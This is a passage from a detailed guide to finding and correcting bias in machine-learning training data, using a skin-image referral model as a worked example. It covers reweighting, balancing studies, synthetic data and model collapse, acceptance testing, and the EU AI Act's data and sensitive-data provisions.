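| Cases too rare to collect | Generate synthetic examples | The generator has hardly seen such cases either |
| Unknown origin, or no usable label | Leave the data out, or don't build the model | The existing service may be just as biased |

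A dataset can have several of these problems at once, and wrong labels should usually be fixed first. If 15% of group B's "do not refer" labels are wrong, giving B's images more weight also gives those mistakes more weight. Collecting more images labelled by the same doctors would add new mistakes at the same rate.

The most direct repair for a group with too few records is to collect more. With 9,500 images of A, the health service needs 2,375 of B for an 80/20 mix, which is 1,875 more than it has. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues note in *Representation Matters* (2021) that the companies named in *Gender Shades* repaired their face software this way, often raising overall accuracy as well. The new images should include both labels and come from clinics that also supply images of A, or the model could use the clinic as a shortcut.

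### Weighting and resampling

A team that can't collect more can make the images it has count for more or less. The weight for each group is

weight = share of the target population ÷ share of the dataset

which is 0.80 ÷ 0.95 ≈ 0.84 for A and 0.20 ÷ 0.05 = 4 for B. The program multiplies the loss on each image by its weight, so A's 9,500 images count as about 8,000 and B's 500 count as 2,000. This changes what training rewards. A change that corrects 100 mistakes on A and causes 90 on B no longer counts as an improvement, because it now gains 84 and loses 360.

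Unequal weights make averages less precise, because a few images now have a large influence. Survey researchers measure this with the effective sample size:

(sum of weights)² ÷ (sum of squared weights) = 10,000² ÷ (9,500 × 0.84² + 500 × 4²) ≈ 6,800

A weighted average over the 10,000 images is therefore about as precise as a plain average over 6,800, if outcomes vary equally in both groups. Giving the two groups equal influence would require weights of about 10 for B and 0.53 for the other group, which would reduce the effective sample size to 1,900. Both weightings still use only 500 images of B, and a disease that appears in none of them has no influence at any weight.

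Resampling has a similar effect. The team can repeat images of B, which adds no information and makes them easier for the model to memorise. Or it can drop images of A, keeping 2,000 to go with B's 500.

### When weights correct selection

Rolf and colleagues point out that the weighted loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss in the whole population, but their setup assumes that each group's records are a random sample of that group. If the 500 images of B mostly show late disease, a weight of 4 increases the influence of late disease on the model without adding any information about early disease.

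Weights can also correct selection bias within a group if the team knows each kind of patient's chance of entering the dataset. In the earlier example, doctors photographed 3 in 10 patients who needed a referral and 1 in 10 of the rest, so 25% of the images were labeled "refer". Weighting each image by 1 divided by its chance of selection gives 2,500 ÷ 0.3 ≈ 8,300 "refer" patients and 7,500 ÷ 0.1 = 75,000 others, which brings the "refer" share to the correct 10%.

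Weighting the images fails if the choice of which patients to photograph depended partly on something unrecorded, such as how worried the patient seemed. It also fails if some patients had no chance of being photographed, because there are no images of them to weight. The pooled COVID-19 X-rays had a version of this problem, since they included no positive images from the American hospital.

Very large weights are unreliable even when they are correct. If the dataset had only five images of B, each would have a weight of 400, and one wrong label would count as much as 400 ordinary images.

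### Evidence for balancing

*Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues, 2021) compared several training methods on four public benchmarks. In one benchmark, the model has to decide whether a celebrity has blond hair. The training set has 22,880 blond women and only 1,387 blond men, so a model can do well by treating "man" as evidence against "blond". The researchers measured worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever combination of label and attribute the model handles worst.

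| Training method | Hair colour | Toxic comments | Average of all four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.7% | 61.3% | 73.5% |
| Reweighting the groups | 84.3% | 72.0% | 78.4% |
| Cutting every group to the size of the smallest | 85.6% | 71.8% | 78.8% |
| Concentrating on the group with the highest loss | 86.9% | 69.9% | 80.5% |

In the hair-colour task, cutting the groups to equal size removed 97% of the images, leaving 5,548 of 162,770, and raised worst-group accuracy by about 6 points.

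Reweighting was less robust. It worked best early in training, and its benefit later faded. Once a model fits every training example almost perfectly, the weights have hardly any loss left to multiply. When the researchers removed early stopping and similar restraints, average worst-group accuracy fell by 12 points with reweighting and by 1.5 points with cutting.

Group labels mattered most when the researchers chose between versions of a model. If they picked the version with the best overall accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method. A team that can collect only a few hundred group labels should therefore put them in the validation set, the examples it uses to compare versions.

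These benchmarks suit balancing unusually well because most of them contain a strong shortcut that balancing removes. In a language task where the shortcut applied to fewer examples, balancing raised worst-group accuracy by only 1 or 2 points. The teams should also balance combinations of group and label. Removing examples to equalize only the label counts did worse than ordinary training on average (69.6%), perhaps because it left even fewer examples of the rarest combinations.

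### Two studies of the same chest X-rays

In *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis*, Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) trained models to detect chest diseases in X-rays, varying the share of women in the training images while holding the number of images constant. When one sex made up only 25% of the images, the models were significantly less accurate on that sex than models trained on equal numbers of men and women. Training on equal numbers did not measurably reduce accuracy on either sex compared with training on that sex alone.

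Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023) used the same two public collections in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* and got a less clear result. Some patients had up to 184 X-rays, so the researchers used one per patient. They preferred an image labelled as diseased, because the software that labelled the images from doctors' reports often seemed to miss disease. The share of women in the training data still affected accuracy, strongly for some diseases, but it didn't explain all the gaps. For collapsed lungs, models did better on men in one collection and better on women in the other, whatever the share of women.

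The researchers also tested whether the gap arose because breast tissue hides part of the lungs. They cropped off the lower two fifths of every image, but the gap remained. They then trained models on one collection and tested them on the other. For collapsed lungs, a large gap between the sexes appeared only when the test images came from the collection of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), wherever the training images came from. Something about that collection seems to cause the gap, possibly its labels or image quality, and adding more images of women to the training set wouldn't fix that.

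### How many records from each group

Rolf and colleagues looked for a rule that would tell a team how to divide a fixed number of records. They modelled the loss on group g as

loss ≈ σ² ÷ n_g^p + τ² ÷ n^q + δ

Here n_g is the number of records from the group and n is the total. The size of σ² shows how much the group's own records matter, and the size of τ² shows how much records of any kind matter. The exponents p and q control how quickly the loss falls as records are added, and δ is the loss that remains however many there are.

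If p and q are the same for every group, the mix with the lowest overall loss gives each group a share proportional to

(population share × σ²)^(1 ÷ (p + 1))

For the health service, suppose that σ² is equal for A and B and that p is 0.5. The best share of training images for group B is then 28%, although B makes up 20% of patients. The first few hundred images of a group improve accuracy more than the next few hundred, so even a team that cares only about overall accuracy should collect more than a proportionate share of images from B.

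Real datasets followed the formula only loosely. In a public collection of skin lesions, images of older patients seemed to help with younger patients, but not the reverse. The fitted values of p were 0.20 for older patients and 0.13 for younger ones, so doubling a group's images would reduce the first part of its loss by only 13% and 9%, respectively.

The researchers also tried using a small pilot to plan a larger collection of book reviews. On average, the recommended mixes did better for the worse-off genre than equal or proportionate mixes. But a single pilot is a poor basis for a precise quota, because across ten random pilots of 5,000 reviews, the recommended share of one genre in a new set of 40,000 ranged from almost nothing to 82%.

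In their experiments, overall loss barely changed across a wide range of mixes, while the losses of individual groups changed a lot. This may be the most useful result for a reviewer, because it means a team can often help a small group without making the average much worse. Weighting worked less well than improving the mix. It helped most when a group was tiny, made little difference on two of the five datasets and made predictions worse on the book reviews.

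### Predicting which groups need their own data

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, tried to explain why balance helps some groups and not others. Their answer concerns the model's internal representation, the list of numbers into which it turns each input before making a decision. They call it the latent separation hypothesis, and the reasoning goes like this:

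1. Treat each list of numbers as a point in space. The last layer of the model draws a boundary between the points it will call "refer" and those it will call "do not refer".
2. Take only the patients with the same correct label, and compare the points for group A with those for group B.
3. If the two clouds overlap, a boundary that suits A also suits B. An image from either group teaches the model much the same thing, so the mix hardly matters.
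4. If the clouds are apart, a boundary learned from A may pass through the wrong part of B's cloud. The model then needs examples from B to put it in the right place.

The researchers coloured handwritten digits red or green and trained a model to tell odd from even. Colour is irrelevant to that task, and red and green digits overlapped in the representation. Removing one colour from the later training data hardly affected accuracy on that colour. Digits above and below five were about twice as far apart as red and green ones. Accuracy on either group fell sharply as its share of the data shrank, because a model that has seen only low digits can't work out that 7 is odd.

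The distance in these comparisons is the total variation distance, which runs from 0 for identical clouds to 1 for completely separate ones. The researchers proved that if the distance is at most ε for both labels, and two models use the same representation but saw different mixes, then

change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

If ε is 0.03 and overall accuracy differs by 1 point, accuracy on B can differ by at most 7 points. A large ε allows a big difference but doesn't guarantee one.

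The experiments on real data started with models that had already learned a task and trained them further on 11 mixes of data. A group's share ranged from 0% to 100%, while the total number of examples stayed the same. On chest X-rays, accuracy on older patients was the same whether or not the further training included any. On skin images, accuracy on pictures from one source was almost 10% lower when the further training left that source out. The more separated the groups were, the more sensitive accuracy was to the mix.

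Three common explanations did worse than separation. Sensitivity did not consistently depend on how rare a group was in the original data, how badly the model first did on it, or how unevenly its labels were split. When the researchers trained a model to keep the groups closer together, its accuracy became less sensitive to the mix, which is some evidence that separation causes the sensitivity.

They then tried the method on two large models for reading X-rays. How an X-ray was taken separated the images more than the patient's sex or ethnicity did. As predicted, balancing the type of view or procedure raised accuracy by 2 or 3 points, while balancing sex or ethnicity did little.

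For the skin images, this suggests measuring the separation between A and B before paying for 1,875 more pictures. Small samples make groups look further apart than they are, so the health service should compare the result with the separation between random splits of the same sizes. The evidence comes from yes-or-no tasks with two groups at a time, and many of the effects were small. Overlap between the groups also doesn't show that the model is accurate on B, since B's labels could be wrong. Alloula and colleagues warn that people could misuse their finding as an excuse not to collect data from marginalised groups.

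### Adding records from other places

When a hospital runs out of its own records, it can add another hospital's to the training data. In *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, Tan, Shen and Chen (2026) tested this with intensive-care records from 12 American hospitals. They trained a model on 1,000 patients from one hospital, added 1,000 from another, and measured the change for each ethnic group.

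The added records helped some groups and hurt others. At one hospital, adding records from any source raised accuracy overall and for white and Black patients, but nearly always lowered it for patients recorded as "Other". Some of that drop may be chance. The group made up 5% of the hospital's patients, so a test set of 400 would include about 20 of them, and each one would change the group's accuracy by 5 percentage points. The researchers repeated each test on five splits of the data, which reduces the effect of chance but doesn't remove it.

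Choosing sources with a larger share of the target group, more of its members or more similar patients did not reliably improve accuracy. Accuracy did track the difference between how often the model predicted the outcome in a group and how often it happened. This link is partly arithmetic, because if 10% of a group die and the model predicts death for 25%, at least 15% of its predictions for that group must be wrong.

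The researchers also tried calibration, which adjusts a finished model's scores so that, for example, 30% of patients with a score of 30% have the outcome. They conclude that choosing a good source and then calibrating works best. Their averages clearly support this only for white patients. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from the best and worst sources for each group.

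| Group | Best source | Best source, calibrated | Worst source | Worst source, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | +2.3 | +2.8 | −3.4 | +1.2 |
| Black | +4.2 | +3.4 | −4.1 | −5.9 |
| Other | +6.1 | +8.7 | −3.4 | −13.0 |

The calibration used only 200 patients, most of them probably white, so the adjustment may have worked best for white patients. After calibrating, a team should check the results for each group, as it would after adding data.

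### Whether a bigger dataset is enough

Some developers hope that bias will shrink as datasets grow. Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, tested image models trained on either LAION-400M or its successor LAION-2B, which is about five times as large. The models were shown photographs of 597 people and had to match each photograph with one of eight descriptions, including "human being", "criminal" and several animals.

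With more data, the models became less likely to choose an animal. But the larger models chose "criminal" more often, by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men, while the smaller models chose it less often, by 20% and 47% (these appear to be percentage points). Only one of the eight descriptions was neutral, so the test exaggerates how often such a model would call someone a criminal in ordinary use. The results still show that the same increase in data can have opposite effects in models of different sizes.

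The two datasets differ in content as well as size. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (Birhane, 2023) found that the rate of hateful content was nearly 12% higher in the larger one. Girrbach and colleagues cite another comparison in which moving to the larger dataset doubled the models' gender skew.

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026), a much broader study, reports results more favourable to size. It tested 194 public models that link images and text. One test used the blond-hair task. The other used artificial pictures in which a city car might appear on a country road beside a cow, to see whether the surroundings misled the model. Models trained on more data tended to have higher worst-group accuracy on both tests, with correlations of 0.57 for hair and 0.41 for cars. The number of parameters had almost no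 correlation with the car results (0.05).

The paper also reports that curated data, for which software selected the better image-caption pairs, scored up to 25 points higher than uncurated data of similar size. That figure compares the average worst-group accuracy of one curated dataset (78.7%) and one unfiltered dataset (54.1%) on the car test, which involves no people. On the hair test, the same two datasets scored 78.0% and 77.7%. Other curated datasets did worse than the unfiltered one on cars, and one of them scored 47.5%. The models also differed in design, so the paper's claim that curation alone explains the 25 points is too strong.

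A fairer comparison is between two datasets of about a billion pairs from the same source, one filtered and one unfiltered. The filtered dataset scored higher on hair (81.1% against 52.7%), but both scored 62.0% on cars. Curation can help, but a team can't assume it will help with the bias it is worried about.

### Swapping group terms

If training text contains a stereotype, a team can add edited copies of the sentences, a method called counterfactual augmentation. For "The nurse said she was tired", a program adds "The nurse said he was tired". Suppose a corpus has 160 sentences that call a nurse "she" and 40 that use "he". After the program adds a swapped copy of every sentence, there are 200 of each, so the word "nurse" no longer predicts the pronoun.

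Simple word replacement causes errors. "Her" can become "him" or "his", and in languages with grammatical gender the program must change other words too. Some swaps produce false statements, such as a man recovering from a hysterectomy. Others change which label is correct, because an insult aimed at one group may be harmless when aimed at another. In medical records, sex can be a real sign of risk, and swapping it would train the model not to use it. Someone should read a sample of the edited sentences before the team trains on them.

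Word swapping also changes only the words on the list. If articles describe women as "caring" and men as "decisive", swapping pronouns removes the direct link between those adjectives and the pronouns, but a model may still connect "caring" with nursing and with first names that weren't swapped. The test should use names and sentences that weren't on the list, because a model can pass a test made from the list and still apply the stereotype elsewhere.

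Images are harder to edit this way. Rotating or brightening a photograph of B makes the model less sensitive to angle and light but doesn't add a new patient. Darkening a photograph of A doesn't reliably show how the same rash would look on darker skin.

### Synthetic examples

A generative model can produce new records. *Beyond Privacy* (2023) describes using such models to add examples of a small group, or to produce a dataset without an unfair link that exists in the real one. It warns that a synthetic dataset that seems fair doesn't guarantee fair predictions. For example, a generator could produce data in which income and repayment are unrelated to a borrower's group. A lender's model trained on that data would still be used on real applicants whose incomes differ by group, and could approve the groups at different rates.

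A generator trained only on the 500 images of B can't produce images of a disease that none of them shows. One trained on a wider collection might, but it also picks up that collection's gaps and stereotypes. A specialist should look at a sample of the generated images, and the team should mark all synthetic records so that they can be removed later.

The risk grows when models are trained repeatedly on other models' output. Suppose 1 case in 1,000 is of a rare type, and a perfectly accurate generator produces 1,000 examples. The chance that none of them is of that type is 37% (0.999 to the power of 1,000). If that happens, a new model trained only on those examples cannot learn the type, so it will be missing from later rounds too. Researchers call this gradual loss model collapse. It affects whatever is rare, which can include small groups of people.

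Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, tested what happens to gender bias when a language model is repeatedly trained on its own writing. They first trained a small model on 27,752 human-written biographies from 28 professions. The model then wrote replacement biographies, either by continuing the first 30 tokens of a real one or by imitating three real examples. They trained it on the replacements and repeated the process five times. Their main measure of bias compares how often the model correctly recognises men's and women's professions, and a higher score means a larger gap.

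| | Gender gap | Correct professions | General knowledge test |
|---|---|---|---|
| After human-written text | 13.2 | 80.1% | 42.1% |
| Continuing biographies, round 1 | 15.8 | 80.8% | 42.0% |
| Continuing biographies, round 5 | 19.4 | 77.4% | 32.1% |
| Imitating examples, round 2 | 18.8 | 78.9% | 38.8% |
| Imitating examples, round 5 | 13.5 | 71.7% | 24.6% |

In the first round of continued biographies, the gap grew while the other scores hardly changed, so a team that tracked only overall performance would have missed the increase. The model got better at predicting its training text in every round, but that is weak evidence of quality because the model had written much of that text itself.

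When the model imitated examples, the gap widened and then closed. By then the model was much worse at recognising professions overall, and its score on the general knowledge test was no better than guessing. A repair hasn't worked if it narrows the gap but gives everyone worse results. The measures were also inconsistent, since the model's preference for stereotyped sentences on another benchmark showed no steady trend.

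This was one small model, and in every round it trained only on its own output, apart from the opening 30 tokens of each continued biography. Most developers would choose a less extreme setup. Proskurina and colleagues cite work showing that keeping enough human-written data in the training set can prevent or slow the collapse. A team that uses synthetic examples should therefore keep its real examples and add the synthetic ones to them.

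### Deciding not to use the data

Some problems have no practical repair. If nobody can say where a set of images came from, the team can leave it out and accept a smaller dataset. If the label is unusable and no better one exists, the team may have to abandon the model. Tan and colleagues list abstaining from AI among the responses researchers have proposed.

The health service could instead use the model only for group A and have doctors assess everyone in B. This avoids the model's mistakes on B, but patients in A could get answers faster than those in B. Doctors also make mistakes, so the useful comparison is between the model and their current decisions on the same patients. If doctors miss more disease in B than the model would, rejecting the model does not protect patients in B.

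### The acceptance test

According to *Machine learning for medical imaging*, test data must match the target population rather than be a random part of the pool that supplied the training data. The usual held-out images aren't good enough for testing a repair, because they come from that same pool and share its selection bias, shortcuts and wrong labels. Weng and colleagues found that even the choice between two respectable test sets could determine whether a large gap appeared.

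For the skin images, the test could work as follows:

1. **Set the standard in advance.** Before training the repaired model, the service writes down which groups it will compare, how much improvement it wants for B and how large a loss it would accept for A.
2. **Collect new patients.** It photographs people as they arrive at the clinics that will use the model, and recruits extra patients from B. None of them may appear in the training data.
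3. **Get better labels.** Specialists decide who needs a referral, without seeing either model's answer or the original doctor's.
4. **Run both models on the same images.** The old and new models then face equally difficult cases, and the service can count which patients changed from wrong to right and from right to wrong.
5. **Report every group separately.** The report should give each group's accuracy before and after, with an interval. A gap alone isn't enough, because it can close when A gets worse.

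Suppose the service tests 400 patients from each group, wants a clear improvement for B, and will accept a loss of up to 2 points for A.

| | Old model | New model | Wrong to right | Right to wrong | Change, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 90% | 89% | 12 | 16 | −1 point (−3.6 to +1.6) |
| Group B | 60% | 70% | 70 | 30 | +10 points (+5.2 to +14.8) |

If b patients change from wrong to right and c from right to wrong, out of n, the interval is

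(b − c)/n ± 1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) ÷ n

The repair clearly helped group B. The result for A is less certain, because the interval includes losses of more than 2 points. To rule out losses that large, the service would need about 2,700 patients from A if the same pattern continued. It could instead decide that a possible loss of 3.6 points for A is worth a gain of at least 5 for B, but it should say that it has changed its standard.

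The most serious mistakes can also be hard to see in an overall accuracy figure. If 10% of patients need a referral, only 40 of the 400 patients from B do. Suppose the old model finds 24 of them and the new one finds 30, with 9 newly found and 3 newly missed. The gain is 15 percentage points, with an interval from −1 to +31. The service can't yet be sure that the new model finds more of the patients from B who need a referral, even though it is clearly more accurate on B overall. The service should report missed cases and unnecessary referrals separately, and it may need to recruit more patients who turn out to need a referral.

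One good result could also come from a lucky training run. Idrissi and colleagues trained each version five times, and one method's worst-group accuracy on hair colour had a standard deviation of 7.7 points between runs. The service should train the model several times with different random starting points, choose a version on the validation set, and only then run the acceptance test. If the model fails and the team uses the same 800 patients to adjust it, those patients' records become validation data, and the next version has to be tested on new patients.

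## What the law requires and what a reviewer should ask to see

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes many of these checks legal duties for AI systems that can seriously affect people. Most of the data duties are in Article 10. They don't apply yet, because the EU postponed them in July 2026, but a team that builds a dataset now may still be using it when they do.

### Which systems Article 10 covers

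Article 10 covers only the systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Some are high-risk because they have a use listed in Annex III of the Act, and others because they are part of a product regulated under an EU safety law listed in Annex I. *A briefing explaining the AI omnibus deal and its proposed changes*, from the European Disability Forum (EDF), gives examples of both. Annex III covers systems that help decide who gets a job, a university place, a loan or social benefits, and Annex I covers AI inside a toy or a medical device.

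A company can exempt a system on the Annex III list if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk, for example because it only sorts applications for a person to read. The company must still enter the system in a public database. EDRi's *The AI Omnibus* (2026), written by a group of civil-rights organisations, points out that the 2026 amendment removed the reasons for the exemption from the public entry. Outsiders therefore can't easily judge whether the exemption was justified.

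The duties in Article 10 fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a system and sells it or puts it into use under their own name. An organisation that uses someone else's system is a deployer. Both definitions are in the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). A provider based outside the EU has the same duties if it sells in the EU. Systems built solely for scientific research are exempt.

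If the health service builds its own model for skin referrals, it is the provider. The model would probably count as a medical device, which would put it under Annex I.

### What Article 10 requires

The European Commission's *Article 10* gives the current text, which applies to training, validation and test data. The table paraphrases the main duties and applies them to the skin images.

| Part of Article 10 | What the provider must deal with | For the skin images |
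|---|---|---|
| 2(b) | How the data was collected, where it came from and, for personal data, its original purpose | Which clinics took the photographs, and whether for treatment or for insurance claims |
| 2(c) | Labelling, cleaning and other preparation | Who decided on "refer", and what the blur filter threw out |
| 2(d) | Assumptions about what the data measures | That a past referral shows a need for a specialist |
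| 2(e) | Whether enough suitable data exists | Whether 500 images of group B are enough |
| 2(f) and (g) | Biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause illegal discrimination, and measures against them | Whether doctors missed more disease in B, and how to correct the labels |
| 2(h) | Gaps that prevent compliance, and how to fill them | Too few early cases from B, and a plan to photograph more |
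| 3 | Relevance, representativeness, errors and completeness | Whether the images suit the patients who will use the service |
| 4 | The place and setting in which people will use the system | Whether hospital photographs suit a model for patients' phone pictures |

Point (d) is the most useful of these for catching a bad proxy. A company selling software to find the sickest patients would have to write down its assumption that medical costs measure illness, and a reviewer could then challenge it. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026), which matches each part of the Act to a technical failure, links point (d) to unrepresentative data and point (c) to inaccurate labels. Point (d) seems to cover bad proxies at least as clearly as it covers unrepresentative data.

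One of the Act's introductory notes, quoted in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026), also applies the standards of relevance, representativeness and accuracy to datasets "including the labels". Point (f) gives special attention to systems whose outputs influence their later inputs, which would include software that sends police to the streets where it previously sent them.

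The article also has gaps. Its requirement about the data's original purpose applies only to personal data, so it wouldn't cover properly anonymised billing records, even though billing codes are just as misleading without the patients' names. The article also sets no maximum difference in accuracy between groups, so a provider could look for bias and take appropriate measures, as required, and still have a model that is noticeably worse for one group.

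### "Sufficiently representative"

Paragraph 3 requires the data to be "sufficiently representative" for the intended purpose and, "to the best extent possible", free of errors and complete. The data must also have appropriate statistical properties, including for the groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used.

The Act gives no figure for "sufficiently". *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) criticized the draft law for this, and argued that providers would decide for themselves what the word meant until standards or guidelines defined it. The official standards are late, so providers still largely decide for themselves.

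Group B's representation ratio of 0.25 therefore neither passes nor fails automatically. The health service could reasonably argue that 500 images are sufficient if a good test found the model equally accurate on A and B. Its case would be much weaker if the model were 90% accurate on A and 60% on B. A reviewer should ask for the health service's argument and the test results that support it.

Several datasets can meet the requirement together even if none does so alone. This is sensible because one clinic will rarely see every kind of patient, but the provider should still test the pooled data for shortcuts.

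### When the rules apply

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, the July 2026 amendment, moved the start of the high-risk rules from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. The stated reason is that the standards and the national authorities weren't ready.

A system already on the market before the rules start to apply to it is exempt unless its design later changes significantly. The exemption covers the whole type and model, so a company that sold one copy in time can keep selling identical copies. EDRi objects that this encourages companies to release systems before the deadline. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

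The amendment also allows the Commission to limit some duties, including those in Article 10, for products whose own safety laws give equal or better protection. The Commission must specify these cases by 2 August 2027. Medical devices could be affected, so the health service can't yet be sure which data rules will apply to its model.

An outsider will not always inspect the data. According to *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026), most providers may assess their own compliance if they keep extensive technical documentation. Many medical devices are an exception because they need approval from an independent body, and that assessment must cover the Act's requirements. Small and medium-sized companies can use a simplified form for the documentation, and the amendment extends this option to somewhat larger firms, which EDRi describes as having fewer than 750 employees. A reviewer may need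 to ask firms that use the form for more detail.

### Checking for bias with sensitive data

A team can't compare a model's accuracy across ethnic groups unless it knows who belongs to them. But a list of people's ethnicities can leak, or someone can use it to discriminate. EU data-protection law generally forbids the use of such "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, and allows only narrow exceptions. (Age and sex aren't special categories, so a team can usually count those under the ordinary rules on personal data.)

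The original AI Act had an exception for providers of high-risk systems that needed sensitive data to find and correct bias. The 2026 amendment moved it to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of high-risk systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. Use of the data must be "strictly necessary" for detecting and correcting bias, and six further conditions apply:

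- No other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would do the job.
- Technical limits restrict reuse, and security includes pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, and the organisation documents that access.
- No other party receives or sees the data.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
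- Its records explain why the sensitive data was strictly necessary.

For the newly added organisations, the bias must also be likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to cause illegal discrimination. Article 4a allows them to check for such bias but doesn't require it. The permission has applied since the summer of 2026, so providers of high-risk systems can prepare before their duties begin.

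Two of the conditions could make checking harder. If no other party may see the group labels, an outside reviewer may have to rely on results the provider calculated. The reviewer should then also ask for the code and the number of people in each group. Once the labels are deleted, a team that retrains its model a year later may have to collect them again to check whether the bias has returned.

### The dispute over Article 4a

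In its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the European Commission argued that correcting bias is a substantial public interest and that systems outside the high-risk class can also discriminate. It described the whole package of amendments as technical and did no impact assessment. Its draft would also have lowered the condition from "strictly necessary" to "necessary".

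In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (January 2026), the EU's data-protection authorities supported the extension in principle, because no list of high-risk systems can include every harmful one and because undetected bias may put more people at risk than the check does. But they asked lawmakers to restore the strict-necessity requirement, limit the permission to sufficiently serious risks, and give examples.

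Equinet and ENNHRI, the European networks of equality bodies and human rights institutions, took a similar view in a March statement. They "generally endorse" the wider permission but want it to require strict necessity, and they worry that collecting sensitive data will become normal. Their statement accompanies *Inbreng College op mondeling overleg Omnibus Digitaal en Omnibus AI* (2026), a letter from the Dutch human rights institute, the College voor de Rechten van de Mens.

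The final law restored the strict necessity requirement and made every safeguard compulsory. It also gives the example of software that assesses applications for public permits or licences. It limits the kinds of bias that count but has no separate test of how serious the risk must be.

Disability and civil-rights groups still objected to the compromise that became law. EDF agrees that AI systems must not discriminate, but its briefing criticises the law for letting organisations use the data without people's consent and decide for themselves whether they need it. Some of this data, such as a signer's face and movements or the voice of someone with atypical speech, can identify a person even when a code replaces their name. EDF fears that companies will use the data to improve their products without paying the people who supplied it.

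EDRi adds that AI tools can re-identify people in pseudonymised data. It also expects authorities to find it harder to notice misuse, because systems outside the high-risk class escape most of the Act's other requirements. ECNL, a civil-society law centre that also signed EDRi's paper, argues in *AI Omnibus* that the change goes against data minimisation, the principle of using no more personal data than a task needs.

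Consent would address part of EDF's objection, and teams should ask for it when they can. But relying on it can bias the audit. Suppose 90% of patients in group A agree to give their ethnicity but only 60% in group B do. If those who refuse are also the ones who distrust doctors and seek care late, the audit will miss many of the patients for whom the model is most likely to fail.

It may be more helpful to distinguish, as Equinet and ENNHRI do, between collecting sensitive data to audit a system and collecting it during development. The acceptance test for the skin model needs group labels for 800 patients, while weighting the training images by group needs labels for all 10,000. It is much easier to argue that labelling the 800 is strictly necessary, and their results would show whether the service has any reason to label the training images.

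The critics are probably right that enforcement is the weakest point. Strict necessity is a demanding condition on paper, but the organisation that wants the data is the first to judge whether the condition is met, and outside the high-risk class that judgement may never be reviewed. This is a reason for regulators to inspect the records Article 4a requires, rather than to forbid the bias checks.

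### Whether disclosure laws let outsiders find bias

Article 10 doesn't cover a general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, unless the model is part of a high-risk system. The AI Act separately requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template the Commission issued in July 2025. The template covers the approximate amount of each type of data, large public datasets, and any use of private, user or synthetic data. Providers that scraped the web must also list the domains that supplied the most content, generally the top 10%.

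California's Assembly Bill 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training datasets. They must give the sources or owners, the approximate number of data points, and the collection period, and state whether the data contains personal information or copyrighted works and whether they cleaned or modified it.

Neither law would let an outsider measure bias in the data. A list of domains can suggest that a corpus is mostly American, and a researcher could download pages from those sites and count the groups they mention. But the researcher wouldn't know which pages the filters removed or how often the model saw the rest. If the developer says only that it cleaned the data, the researcher also can't tell whose writing was deleted.

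*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) concludes that judging representativeness takes either a sufficiently large random sample or full access to the data, and that existing policy often requires neither. A random sample would be a much smaller demand than full publication. If a dialect made up 5% of the documents, an auditor could estimate that share to within about half a percentage point from 10,000 randomly chosen documents. The auditor would also need a sample of the rejected documents to check the filters.

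For now, an outsider can test the finished model for unequal results, but the summaries won't show where most of those results came from. A business that buys a high-risk system can learn more, because the Act's rules on instructions for users cover relevant information about the datasets. The buyer can also ask for further information in the contract.

### Health data

The most detailed guidance for medical datasets is voluntary. STANDING Together, a project that involved more than 350 people from 58 countries, published 29 recommendations in December 2024, 18 for people who document datasets and 11 for people who use them.

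Whoever documents a dataset should explain why and how it was collected, which groups it includes or leaves out, how those groups are defined, and any known biases. People who use the dataset should decide in advance which groups could be harmed in their setting, then compare the model's performance across those groups and report where there is too little data to support a conclusion.

These recommendations go further than Article 10 in one practical respect, because they include reporting the limitations to later users as well as management by the developer. The documentation for the skin images might state that 5% show group B, that few of those show early disease, and that nobody verified the labels. A buyer could then see that the dataset isn't suitable for finding early disease in group B.

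Many medical datasets don't record enough to meet this standard. In 2021, David Wen and colleagues reviewed 21 public collections containing 106,950 skin images. Only 2,436 images, or 2.3%, had a recorded skin type. Ten of those showed brown skin and one showed dark brown or black skin. The rest could have included many more people with dark skin, but nobody could count them or measure a model's accuracy on them.

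Walston and colleagues found the same problem in commercial radiology AI products. A hospital should therefore require accuracy figures for each group of patients before buying a product, or run its own test before relying on it.

### The reviewer's list

A provider can fill in every form without examining the data. A reviewer can check this most quickly by picking one figure from the report and asking someone to reproduce it from the records. It also helps to ask what the team changed because of the checks. If ten checks on a real dataset led to no changes, the checks were probably not thorough, though the dataset may be unusually clean.

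A reviewer can also check the dates, because a bias assessment written the week before release, months after training finished, can't have influenced which data the team collected.

| Check | Evidence to ask for | Sign of a check done only on paper |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The intended use and target population, written down before training | "Representative" data, with no population named |
| Origin | Dates, collection method and original purpose, with unknown facts marked | "Various sources", and nothing marked unknown |
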